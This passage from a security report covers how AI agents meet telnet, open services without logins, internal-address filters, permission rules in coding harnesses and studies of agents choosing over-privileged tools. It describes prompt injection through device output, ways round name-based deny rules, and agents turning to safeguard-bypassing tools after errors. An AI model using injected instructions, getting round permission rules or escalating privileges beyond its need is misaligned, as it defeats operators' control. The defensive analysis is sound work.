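Censys tried to count only the affected servers by matching the form of the greeting they send. It found 3,130 in late January and 3,362 on 18 March. The first count is about 0.4% of Shadowserver's 800,000 addresses, so the great majority of those addresses were probably not running the GNU server in its usual form. Matching by greeting may miss devices whose makers changed it, and probably includes patched machines, since a fix need not alter the greeting. The small rise by March is therefore weak evidence about how many people had patched.

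Neither count includes machines reachable only from inside an organisation's network. An agent that manages routers would usually work inside such a network, so public scans provide little information about the telnet servers it could reach.

hrbrmstr and Orbie (2026) report in *2026-01-14* that the telnet traffic GreyNoise's sensors observed fell by 59% on 14 January, six days before the flaw became public, and stayed down. Traffic from five countries disappeared from the data. They say the fall may be connected to the flaw or may be a coincidence. The sensors record traffic that reaches them, much of it from people looking for machines to attack, so the fall does not show that fewer devices accept telnet.

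Telnet is still a common target. *Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic* (2026) found ports 23 and 2323 among the five most heavily targeted high-risk ports. Port 2323 is a common alternative port for telnet, so a rule that covers only port 23 would miss telnet traffic on 2323.

### When a language model is the client

The official alerts do not cover language models, so both the risks to an agent that uses telnet and the measures against them are mostly inferred from how the protocol works.

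The most obvious problem with telnet is that it sends passwords unencrypted. An MCP server such as Juniper's can keep the password out of the model's context, but if it connects over telnet, anyone recording the network traffic can still read the password.

Even with such a server, a password can accidentally get into the model's context and the harness's transcript. Telnet servers normally stop echoing characters while a user types a password. But a program that logs in automatically has to recognise the prompts in a stream of text, and if it sends the password while the server is still waiting for a username, the server may echo it. The password is then part of the session's output, which goes to the model unless the tool server removes it. This could also happen in an SSH session if the administrator then has to log in to a second machine by typing at a prompt, but every telnet login uses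 prompts.

A less obvious problem is that someone who controls a machine along the route can change the replies, and neither the telnet client nor the model can detect this. Suppose an agent asks an old switch which of its ports are active. The attacker might report a broken link as working, so that the agent tells its user that a repair has succeeded. The attacker might also add a sentence addressed to the model, such as an instruction to send the switch's configuration to another machine. A human engineer would probably find such a sentence suspicious in a list of ports, but a model might follow it.

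SSH prevents tampering in transit if the client checks the server's key. It doesn't protect against harmful text already on the device, such as a port description written by someone else, so prompt injection remains possible over SSH, though fewer people can attempt it. With either protocol, an agent that reads device output is safer if it has no other tool that could send data to strangers. With telnet, it also makes sense to check important results against a source that doesn't depend on the same connection, such as a separate monitoring system.

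Telnet can also expose secrets that the model has never received. Programs commonly get settings, including passwords and access keys, through environment variables, which are named values that a process passes to the programs it starts. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of security flaws, warned in an older note that a malicious telnet server could obtain these values from some clients by requesting them. It added that many applications have telnet functions built in, so programs not named telnet may also be affected.

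The same kind of leak appeared again in GNU's client in 2026. The security company SentinelOne lists access keys for cloud services among the data the leak could expose. According to the announcement Coopersmith forwarded, version 2.8 stops the client from sending values the user has not chosen to share.

An agent could therefore leak a key just by connecting to the wrong server, even if the model never printed or read the key. Harnesses often start a shell with the user's environment variables, and a telnet program started from that shell would normally inherit them. The administrator can remove secrets from the environment before the shell starts, which also protects against other leaks. An up-to-date client helps too, but only if the agent uses it instead of another program with telnet built in.

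### Disabling or confining telnet

The official advice is to switch off the telnet server if possible and otherwise to limit who can reach it. In its January alert, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommended that organisations unable to install the fix immediately stop running telnetd, or use firewall rules or network segmentation to restrict its ports to authorised users. York University gives similar advice, specifying that only trusted management networks should have access. heise online's *Telnet* (2026), a news report on the March flaw, recommends allowing only fully trusted machines to connect, or preferably using an encrypted service such as SSH instead.

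The updates fix only the particular flaws in the alerts, so telnet is still unsafe after they are installed. Version 2.8 repairs the login check, but anyone on the route can still read the session. If a device supports both SSH and telnet, there is little reason to leave telnet on, especially when an agent will be using the device. An agent that gets an SSH error may try telnet next, and turning telnet off prevents this.

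The argument for keeping telnet is that some equipment has no alternative. Some industrial and scientific devices have only a serial port, an old type of connector for a direct cable, and their owners attach a converter that makes the port available over telnet. Changing to SSH means reconfiguring or replacing the converter. Other devices have a built-in telnet server, and the owner would have to replace a machine that otherwise works well. The risk may be acceptable if very few people can reach the connection, and an agent that can read such a device may be useful.

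Administrators usually protect old devices by connecting their telnet ports to a separate management network, which carries no ordinary traffic and is open to only a few machines. This keeps out attackers from the internet and most of those on the office network, but a person or program on the management network can still read every session. An agent with a general-purpose shell should not run on that network, because it and any malicious software it installed could read those sessions and reach every device there.

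A gateway close to the old device can further shorten the part of the route where traffic is readable. The agent sends its requests to the gateway over an encrypted connection, and the gateway uses telnet only for the last stretch, ideally a single cable. If the encrypted tunnel ends at the edge of the building instead, the traffic crosses the building's internal network as ordinary, readable telnet.

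For an agent, the gateway is also a natural place to run the tool server, with its stored logins, command filter and log. The model then needs no direct connection to the telnet port. Each old device should have its own password that isn't used anywhere else, since someone may eventually read it from the network traffic. Like any tool server that holds logins, the gateway needs its own login check and regular updates.

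## Services that answer without a login

An unauthenticated service carries out network requests without checking who sent them. Many databases, control panels, model servers and MCP servers work this way, some by default.

Developers usually wrote services that answer without a login for a single machine, where only the user's own programs could connect, or for a company's internal network, where a firewall kept strangers out. They treated being able to reach the service as permission to use it, so nobody had to create accounts or distribute passwords. This was reasonably safe as long as every program that could connect acted only for people with permission.

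### Why an agent breaks the assumption

An agent on a company's server connects from inside the network, so its requests to a database there look the same as those of any other local program. If the model follows a prompt injection in a web page or email, the stranger who wrote it gains some use of the agent's position in the network, even though the firewall blocks the stranger's own connections. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, concludes that MCP servers must treat the arguments of every tool call as untrusted.

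This can happen without a shell. A tool that fetches any web address can also fetch internal ones, and many internal services use HTTP. Security engineers call this flaw server-side request forgery because an outsider can make software on a server send requests that its owner never intended. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a survey of MCP servers on the internet, flagged it in 29 of 414 servers, about 7%. The tests relied partly on indirect signs, so the count is an estimate.

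A missing login also removes a safeguard against honest mistakes, such as an agent taking a live database for a test copy.

### What each kind exposes

**Databases and caches.** An open database exposes everything stored in it, and usually lets anyone who connects change or delete the data. A cache, which keeps copies of data that programs need quickly, may hold personal details or login sessions. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) recounts how three popular products changed their defaults after widespread break-ins. Redis has refused outside connections since 2016 unless the administrator allows them. MongoDB changed its settings after attackers wiped over 27,000 databases in January 2017 and demanded ransoms, and Elasticsearch turned security on by default in version 8.0.

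The standard way to secure a service that answers without a login is to require a password, block the port with a firewall, and accept connections only on the loopback address (localhost), which a machine uses to connect to itself. The firewall and the loopback restriction do not stop an agent running on the same machine. If the service is a database, the administrator should give the agent its own account, with access only to the tables and operations it needs.

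**Administration interfaces** are the control panels of routers, storage systems, monitoring software and similar products. They expose settings, and some let the caller create accounts or run programs, as does the control socket of a container system. The security company Intruder examined about a million services on machines whose names suggested AI software and found many that appeared freshly installed and had no authentication. The owner should finish the setup, turn on the login and limit access to a management network.

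A program on a rented virtual machine can request information about that machine from the cloud metadata service, at the address 169.254.169.254, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft all use. The information often includes temporary credentials for the customer's cloud account. The service doesn't require a password because it exists to give a program its first credential. Instead, the provider makes the address reachable only from the machine itself, so any agent running there can reach it too.

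For protection, Google and Microsoft require a particular header in each request, and the newer version of Amazon's service requires the program to obtain a short-lived token first. These checks stop many simple page-fetching tools, which cannot send such requests, but an agent with a shell can. The administrator should therefore also block the address from the agent's environment and give the virtual machine credentials with few rights, or none if its programs don't need them.

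Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own hardware, has no built-in login. According to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, it accepts connections only from the same machine by default, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. Anyone who can reach it can list the models, run them at the owner's expense and, as LeakIX reports, in some cases copy privately trained ones. Owners can prevent this by keeping Ollama on the loopback address or, if other people need it, putting it behind a proxy that checks a key.

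Ollama's developers have rejected several contributions that would have added a login, arguing that a proxy can handle authentication. LeakIX calls this negligence and says nobody sets up the proxy. Its scan can't show that, because it would not count owners who did. But the history of Redis and MongoDB suggests that many users keep the first setup that works, and adding an optional key would take the developers little work.

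An MCP server that requires no login lets anyone who can reach it use its tools. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* sorted servers by the names of their tools and found 1,056 that appeared to offer database queries and 687 that appeared to offer some control of the underlying system. Roughly 90 had a tool with a name like `run_command`. Censys did not call any of the tools, so it did not confirm that they work. One server that listed what looked like a company's production keys was probably a decoy.

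### How many are exposed

Studies of MCP exposure usually gather candidate addresses, send each one the protocol's opening message and count the correct replies. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 28,715 candidates from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They checked 100 of the confirmed servers by hand and found one false positive. Padilla combined eleven sources, including certificate records and MCP directories, while Censys used its own scanner. In *Exposing the Unseen*, Goldberg searched Shodan in 2025. For model servers, insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated a Shodan search that Cisco's researchers had made seven months earlier.

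| Source | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | MCP servers, 2025 | 1,862; all 119 checked by hand listed their tools without a login |
| Censys | MCP services, 28 April 2026 | 12,520 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Live MCP servers, published May 2026 | 7,973; 3,233 (40.55%) exposed tools without authentication |
| Padilla | MCP servers, 21 July 2026 | 464; 106 (23%) exposed tools without any credential |
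| SentinelLABS | Different Ollama hosts seen over 293 days | 175,108; 36% seen only once |
| LeakIX | Ollama servers without authentication, February 2026 | 12,269 |
| insecurestack | Ollama servers in one Shodan search, April 2026 | Over 25,000 |

The totals are not directly comparable. SentinelLABS counted every host that appeared at any time in almost ten months, while LeakIX reported the servers exposed at one time. SentinelLABS also identified a persistent core of about 23,000 hosts, which is much closer to the other two Ollama figures. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) repeats a higher estimate from the security company Cyera without explaining how Cyera arrived at it.

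Growth is equally hard to measure. Censys' count passed 21,000 by 6 May, but the company had begun collecting this data only on 24 April, so the scanner may have been finding servers that already existed for much of the rise. The Shodan search for Ollama returned 1,139 servers in September 2025 and over 25,000 in April 2026, partly because Shodan had got better at recognising them. Servers also come and go quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later.

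Zhou and colleagues probably have the best available figure for the share of MCP servers with no login, 41%, because they had the largest sample and sorted it by type of authentication. Padilla's most prominent figure, 91.8%, is the share of servers without OAuth, a standard way of granting access described below. Padilla's paper at one point calls these servers unauthenticated, but some of them require a key or a fixed token instead. Zhou and colleagues found that about 70% of servers lack OAuth, compared with the 41% that have no authentication at all.

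An open server isn't necessarily dangerous. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations. One, however, gave access to more than 5,000 customer records, with names, phone numbers and addresses. Its owner had intended it for internal use and left out the login. For model servers, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reports that 57% of requests for text to a sample of 384 Ollama services succeeded.

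SentinelLABS reports that over 48% of Ollama hosts advertise tool calling and treats this as a sign that they can execute code. That probably overstates the risk, because the scan does not show how many hosts have a harness connected to anything sensitive.

Owners cannot assume that an open server will go unnoticed. Stevens (2026) reports in *How many states are there in the United States?* that decoy machines received many requests from people looking for open models to use. A SANS Internet Storm Center contributor found systematic searches for MCP servers in two weeks of logs from a small web host that ran none.

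### What the MCP specification requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional in the current specification, dated 28 July 2026. A server that supports authorisation over HTTP should follow the specification's scheme. A server that exchanges messages with the host application through standard input and output, without using the network, should instead take any credentials it needs from its environment. Unlike "must", "should" in the specification allows exceptions for good reason.

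The scheme is based on OAuth 2.1. The client gets a token from an authorisation server, usually after the user logs in and agrees, and must send it with every request. The MCP server must check the token and reject the request if the token is invalid or was not issued for that server. It must not pass on tokens meant for other services. Clients should request only the permissions they need, so a token for reading files need not allow writing them.

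Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires all servers that use HTTP to check the Origin header, in which a browser names the website that a request came from. This check is meant to stop a web page from using an MCP server on the visitor's own computer. Other programs need not send the header, so the check has little effect on them. The specification also recommends that a server running locally accept connections only on the loopback address, and that every server authenticate all connections.

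The rules above show that the specification has binding security requirements, although Syed writes that it has none. A server on the public internet can still offer its tools to everyone without a login and break no mandatory rule. This is reasonable for a server that only reports the weather, but a poor default for one that reads a customer database. Padilla recommends that software kits for building HTTP servers turn OAuth on unless the developer disables it. This seems better, because public servers could still opt out, and a developer who forgot to add a login would get one anyway.

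OAuth also has to be set up correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each. The most common kind of flaw, found in 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets new clients register automatically. The July specification discourages this method and keeps it only for compatibility. Every server in the test supported it, so the result may not apply to servers that register clients in other ways.

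Even a perfect login does not stop a prompt injection, because the model's requests carry a valid token, so narrow permissions still matter.

### Refusing internal addresses by default

An agent's operator often cannot add a login to every service nearby, but can stop the agent from connecting to them. Most of the services described above have addresses in a few reserved ranges:

- Private addresses, for machines on an internal network, begin with 10, with 192.168, or with 172.16 to 172.31.
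- Loopback addresses begin with 127.
- Link-local addresses, which include the metadata service, begin with 169.254.

IPv6, the newer address system, has equivalent ranges. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that MCP clients block all these ranges when fetching login-related URLs, except loopback during development.

A filter that compares only names is not enough, because an ordinary-looking name can lead to an internal address, and looking up the same name again can return a different address. Syed therefore recommends that MCP servers that fetch URLs check the IP address when they connect and again at every redirect.

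Docker's *Network policies* describes how the company's experimental agent sandboxes send web traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox. By default, the proxy allows access to the public internet and blocks private, loopback and link-local ranges. The sandbox blocks direct connections over other protocols, including those most databases use. One of Docker's examples is meant to block metadata services but lists only private and loopback ranges, so anyone writing a list from scratch should add the link-local range.

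OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar filter, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* shows that the protection depends on two settings. Commands have no network access by default. If the user turns on access without turning on the network proxy, commands can connect anywhere, including to internal addresses. With the proxy on, Codex blocks internal addresses even when the hostname is on the user's list of allowed sites. Docker skips the address check for hostnames the user has explicitly allowed, so its users need to be more careful about which ones they allow. OpenAI warns that its check of hostname lookups is imperfect and recommends controls at a lower level of the network if hostile lookups are a concern.

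These filters apply only to traffic from inside the sandbox, so an MCP server running elsewhere needs its own restrictions. Open services with public addresses also remain reachable unless the operator uses an allowlist.

### The developer's test server

Blocking loopback addresses interferes with ordinary programming. A developer building a website usually runs it on their own computer first, at an address such as `localhost:3000`, so an agent that cannot open the site cannot check its work.

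The simplest solution is to run the test server inside the sandbox with the agent. The connection then never leaves the sandbox, and the developer doesn't need an exception. This is harder if the site depends on a large database or on another program that runs only on the developer's machine.

For those cases, both products allow narrow exceptions. In Docker's sandbox, the developer adds `localhost` with a port number, which opens only that port. Codex accepts a rule for `localhost` or for one exact local address, but not a general wildcard. Codex also has a setting that opens local and private addresses more widely. This may expose every open database and control panel nearby, though developers may be tempted to use it when something fails for no obvious reason. With Docker, they can check the log of blocked requests to find which address the agent needed.

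An exception is only as safe as the service it lets the agent reach. If the test site is connected to the live customer database, the agent can reach customer data through it, so the developer should use invented data on the site instead.

Blocking local services by default is worth it for most programming work, because it requires only one extra rule per project. It takes more work inside companies that keep their package servers, documentation and code on private addresses, because an agent there may need a dozen exceptions. An agent that manages routers needs private addresses for nearly everything it does. Its operator should list the individual devices instead of opening the whole range, since the same range may also contain databases and control panels that have no login.

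## Permissions on tools and commands

The harness checks each tool call against permission rules written by the user or an administrator before running it. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code, instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but not what the software permits.

The file that holds the rules also needs protection, because an agent that can edit it can give itself permissions. Codex's default sandbox makes the project's Codex settings folder read-only. Claude Code treats its own folder as a protected path, except in a mode that skips all prompts. Anthropic recommends that mode only for isolated environments.

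In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that software should decide whether to permit each tool call as it is made, instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start of the session.

### Tools, calls and arguments

Rules can limit which tools the harness shows the model, which calls it runs, and which arguments it accepts. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, give the example of an agent that summarises an email. It has no use for tools that send, forward or delete messages. If the harness offers them anyway, preventing misuse depends on the model refusing any instruction planted in the email. If the agent also has to answer mail, the developer can show it the sending tool but have the harness ask the user to approve each call, or accept only recipients inside the company.

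Hiding a tool from the model is the strictest of these limits, but only if the harness also rejects calls to hidden tools, because a model can guess a hidden tool's name or copy it from a web page.

In Claude Code, a deny rule containing only a tool's name removes that tool from the model's context. A deny rule with a pattern after the name, such as `Bash(rm *)`, leaves the command shell available and blocks only matching commands. Deny and ask rules can also match the value of a single input. Allow rules can't do this for arbitrary inputs, because one acceptable value doesn't make the whole call safe.

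Rules match inputs literally. If the model omits an input, no rule on that input matches, so a rule that blocks a risky value has no effect when the tool uses that value by default.

### Allow, ask and deny rules

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have similar rules under different names. OpenAI's *Rules* describes the Codex rules, which OpenAI still labelled experimental in its spring 2026 documentation.

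| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Run without asking | Allow | Allow |
| Ask the user first | Ask | Prompt |
| Refuse | Deny | Forbidden |
| If several rules match | Deny beats ask, and ask beats allow | The most restrictive rule applies |
| What a command rule compares | The command's text, with `*` for any text | The first words of the command |
| What the rules cover | Nearly all tools | Commands that run outside the sandbox |

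When rules conflict, neither product gives priority to the more specific one. Suppose an administrator denies every command that starts with `aws`, the program for managing Amazon's cloud, but allows `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files. Claude Code still blocks `aws s3 ls`. To permit only that command, an administrator should leave out the broad deny rule, allow the command, and have the harness ask about or refuse everything else.

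A single line can contain several commands. Codex and Claude Code both split simple lines and check each part, so permission for `git add` doesn't extend to a deletion later in the same line. If a script contains variables, loops or other advanced features, Codex treats it as a single command and doesn't apply rules for the commands inside it. Claude Code checks deny and ask rules even against commands inside a loop.

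Rules can come from the user, the project or the organisation. In Claude Code, a deny rule from any of these overrides an allow rule from the others. A project's deny and ask rules apply immediately, but its allow rules take effect only after the user chooses to trust the folder. Otherwise a stranger's code could include rules that allow commands to run on the user's machine.

An extension that Anthropic calls a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would otherwise block, unless the machine has settings managed by an organisation or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login. Individual users should therefore be as careful about installing mods as about writing rules.

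### Marks supplied by the tool's author

An MCP server can label its tools with annotations, which briefly describe a tool's effect, such as whether it only reads data or can destroy it. Annotations save the administrator from classifying every tool by hand. But the server's author supplies them, and the harness usually cannot check them against the code.

OpenAI's Codex always asks for approval before it calls a tool marked as destructive, even if the tool is also marked read-only. The user gets an unnecessary prompt if a tool's author mistakenly marks a harmless tool as destructive, but if the author leaves the mark off a tool that deletes data, this particular protection doesn't apply.

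An annotation is therefore a good reason to restrict a tool, but not to trust it. An organisation that uses other people's MCP servers should keep its own list of which tools make changes and review it after updates, since a tool can gain new functions without changing its name.

### A rule on a name compared with a rule on an effect

A company that wants an agent to edit code but never publish it to the shared repository can't rely on a Claude Code rule that denies commands beginning with `git push`. Git accepts options between those two words, and a command written that way publishes the code without matching the rule. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form the model usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program.

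The company can instead give the agent a read-only account on the repository, like the read-only router accounts described earlier. This restriction is stronger because the server rejects any change, however the agent words the command.

The name rule is still useful because it gives the model an immediate refusal and prevents the common mistake of publishing work just because that is the usual next step. It shouldn't be the only protection against prompt injection.

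An allow rule that is too narrow gives the user an extra prompt, while one that is too wide lets commands that nobody considered run without a prompt. For example, a rule that allows every git command also allows an option that makes git start another program. Anthropic recommends putting the wildcard after the word that determines the action, as in `git log *`, which allows only reading the history.

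Rules on files have the same weakness as rules on command names. In Claude Code, a rule against reading a file covers the built-in file tools and the common commands that Claude Code recognises, but not a Python script that opens the file. Blocking every program from reading the file requires enforcement by the operating system.

### A policy for reading router status

Suppose a company wants an agent to report the state of its routers and do nothing else to them. Its MCP server, named `routers`, offers the tools `get_status` and `change_config`. In Claude Code, the administrator could write:

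```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["mcp__routers__get_status"],
    "deny": ["mcp__routers__change_config",
             "Bash", "PowerShell", "Monitor"]
  }
}
```

The deny rules remove the tool for making changes and the three tools that run commands, which the agent could otherwise use to open its own SSH or telnet session. The administrator also selects `dontAsk` mode, which makes Claude Code refuse any call it would normally ask about.

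The rules in this file can't limit the arguments of `get_status`, because Claude Code ignores rules in settings files that add an argument pattern to an MCP tool. The server has to check the arguments instead. It accepts a router's name only if the name is on its device list, and it accepts one item from a fixed set: `interfaces`, `neighbours` or `version`. For each item, it sends the router one command that an engineer wrote beforehand, so no text from the model reaches the router. The administrator can add a second check with a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before each tool call and that can refuse the call.

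| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Status of `interfaces` on a listed router | The server returns the status |
| The same item on a machine that is not on the list | The harness permits the call, but the server returns an error |
| A configuration change | The harness does not offer the tool and refuses the call |
| A tool that a later update adds to the server | The harness refuses it because no rule allows it |

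The last row shows why the allow rule names only one tool. A wildcard for all tools on the server would also permit any tools added in the server's next version.

If an engineer later wants temperature readings, the agent can't provide them until someone adds them to the server. Letting `get_status` accept any command that displays information would be quicker, but some of those commands print the full configuration, which may include passwords. Because status reports rarely need new items, the occasional edit is worth the trouble.

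### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

Ask rules work only if the user reads the prompts. People tend to stop checking requests after they have approved many of them, which is called approval fatigue. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says the problem gets worse when an engineer runs several agents at once and has to switch between their prompts.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber attributes an earlier figure of 93% to Anthropic's own data. Most requests are probably for safe commands, so these high approval rates don't prove that users are careless.

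Hyrax reports an Anthropic study in which testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands they had the chance to block, or 13.6%. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

That decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain the low starting point, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved more than four in five dangerous commands. Perhaps they struggled to recognise danger in a line of code, or had approved similar prompts in their own work for months. Either way, a short break or a reminder to pay attention would probably not help much.

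According to the same report, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. People may find a plan easier to judge than a command because it describes the goal and the steps towards it in ordinary language. Developers also have reasons to reject a plan that are unrelated to safety, so the difference doesn't reflect vigilance alone.

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which the classifier, instead of the user, reviews actions. It introduced the mode in March 2026 and, according to Hightower (2026), made it the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August. The study supports the change, though the classifier still missed 116 dangerous commands. The two catch rates also omit false alarms, so a reviewer that blocked every command would catch 100%. If the classifier often blocked harmless commands, the agent would be slow,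 and its users might turn the classifier off.

Codex has a similar option, in which a second agent reviews requests that would otherwise go to the user. This agent looks for attempts to send data out, search for credentials, weaken security or destroy things. If the review fails or takes too long, the action does not run.

Sandboxing reduces the number of permission prompts but doesn't change who answers them. Most commands can run without approval inside limits that the operating system enforces. Anthropic's October 2025 post *Beyond permission prompts* reports 84% fewer prompts in the company's internal use. Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies count different things in different products, so the figures don't show that one sandbox works better.

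When sandboxing is on, Claude Code by default ignores a rule that requires approval for every shell command, because the sandbox replaces it. Narrower rules, such as one that requires approval for each `git push`, still produce a prompt. This division is sensible because the user sees few prompts, and those that remain concern actions with effects outside the sandbox.

### Policies that change with the task

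The rules described so far stay the same until somebody edits them, but researchers have also built systems that adjust an agent's permissions to its current task and enforce them outside the model. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes three of them. Progent checks tool calls against explicit privilege policies. MiniScope works out a hierarchy of permissions and limits the agent to those its task needs. AgenTRIM restricts which tools the agent is offered at each step.

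*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) reports that Progent can narrow a policy automatically but needs approval to widen it. This limits the harm from a mistake by the software, because a policy that becomes too narrow may interrupt the task, but the agent can't gain new access without approval.

Like AgenTRIM, Iyer and Suresh Babu's system, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, controls which tools the model is shown at each step. People first write a contract for every tool, listing what it needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. For the test, two annotators assigned the risk levels and settled disagreements by choosing the higher level.

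During a task, the software keeps a record of established facts. It shows the model a risky tool only if the tool lies on a suitable path to the goal and the record contains the required authorisation. For example, the email tool stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

To choose a path, the software adds up the number of steps and a penalty for risk:

cost of a path = number of steps + λ × total risk

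A low-risk tool has a risk of 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The operator sets λ, which determines how much extra work the software will do to avoid risk. At the default value of 2, a high-risk step has a weight of 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the software chooses a path of up to eight low-risk steps instead. At λ = 0, it takes the shortest path.

In tests with seven hosted models, the system eliminated the high-risk calls that injected text was meant to trigger, and agents still completed tasks that needed authorised use of risky tools. The protection failed when injected text could forge an authorisation, for instance if the software accepted a statement in the email itself that the recipient was confirmed. The system also can't prevent misuse of a properly authorised tool, or a wrong argument such as an incorrect payment amount.

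The contracts require the most work. A company with a few dozen stable tools could write them and keep them up to date. They are much less practical for a command shell, whose effects depend on the command the model writes.

### When agents choose a stronger tool than they need

Even with well-chosen permissions, an agent often has several permitted tools that could do the same job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose the least powerful tool that works. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and computer infrastructure. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six simulated tools, three with ordinary privileges and three that have broader privileges or bypass a safeguard. Two models and human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task by itself.

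In one scenario, the agent has to enrol a student in a course. It can use three ordinary registration tools or a stronger administrative tool that ignores the enrolment rules. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, and the second succeeds. The stronger tools work on the first call. The agent has five turns, and the benchmark counts a violation if the agent uses a stronger tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

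Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and less than 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Companies have since released newer models, so these rates are weak evidence about the best agents available now.

Most of GPT-5.2's violations followed an error. It chose a stronger tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An operator could therefore watch an agent handle routine work for weeks and notice the problem only when a service goes down.

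Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce violations. In one test, it lowered a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's violation rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A Ministral model's violation rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. This makes sense because a request such as enrolling a student is legitimate, and the problem is only in how the agent fulfils it.

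Yang and colleagues then trained models to prefer weaker tools. They first showed the models good examples, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded finishing with ordinary tools and penalised turning to a stronger one too early. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability. The training scenarios were new, but their ordinary tools also failed once and then worked. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning that a second attempt always succeeds, which is not true of real services.

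**Prompts and labels.** Parkinson and colleagues ran the same scenarios on eight models to test two simpler measures. One was an instruction to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry at the same permission level after a failure. The other was a label on each tool with its type of access and a privilege rating from 1 to 10. Each table cell gives the percentage of scenarios with a violation, followed by the percentage that the agent completed without using a stronger tool.

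| Model | Neither | Instruction | Labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 / 6.4 | 29.8 / 11.0 | 40.6 / 5.0 | 16.2 / 12.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 / 18.8 | 9.9 / 39.5 | 19.1 / 21.5 | 2.9 / 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 / 3.9 | 5.0 / 18.8 | 5.7 / 5.7 | 0.9 / 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 / 5.5 | 3.9 / 19.9 | 5.5 / 14.2 | 1.7 / 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 50.9 | 1.5 / 68.9 | 2.4 / 52.4 | 0.0 / 65.8 |
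| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 / 11.9 | 0.7 / 30.0 | 1.1 / 14.7 | 0.9 / 20.0 |

The second number in each cell matters more because the benchmark doesn't count a violation if the agent tries each ordinary tool once and then uses a stronger one, even if retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. With labels alone, DeepSeek's violations fell by more than two thirds, but the share of scenarios in which it used a stronger tool at some point rose from 62.9% to 71.3%. The labels mostly made it try the ordinary tools first. The instruction kept agents away from the stronger tools more effectively, probably because it told them to retry.

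Claude Sonnet 4.6 had low completion rates for a different reason. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the stronger tools. The benchmark counts this as a failure to complete the task, but many administrators would prefer it to an unapproved override.

To check that the labels' content mattered, Parkinson and colleagues also tried labels that gave each tool's response time. These did not significantly reduce violations in any model and raised them in two. In a smaller test on two models, the researchers made 30% of the privilege costs random, and the labels kept most of their effect. This suggests that imperfect labels would still help an administrator, but also that a model would follow a label that an attacker had changed.

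The original study found that prompting gave only limited help once errors accumulated, while the later one found that it roughly halved violations in the same small model, Qwen3-8B. The agent with both the instruction and the labels still used a stronger tool in 63.4% of scenarios. An operator who never wants an agent to use an administrative override should remove the tool. For tools the agent sometimes needs, the instruction is worth including.

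### Permissions that are too wide or too narrow

One objection to task-based permissions is that nobody can set them correctly, because a task's needs are often unclear until the work has begun. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa illustrate this with a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores software projects. With a common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can access. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one project, but it also needs write permission if it then has to fix the code.

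Under one proposal, an agent has a small set of permanent permissions and borrows others for a limited time. Each loan uses part of a budget, and more powerful permissions use more of it. In the researchers' worked example, the agent reads the code first, requests write access only when it has found the fault, and returns it after six minutes, using 93 units in total. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. The researchers chose these numbers to illustrate the idea, so the example is not evidence that agents would behave this way.

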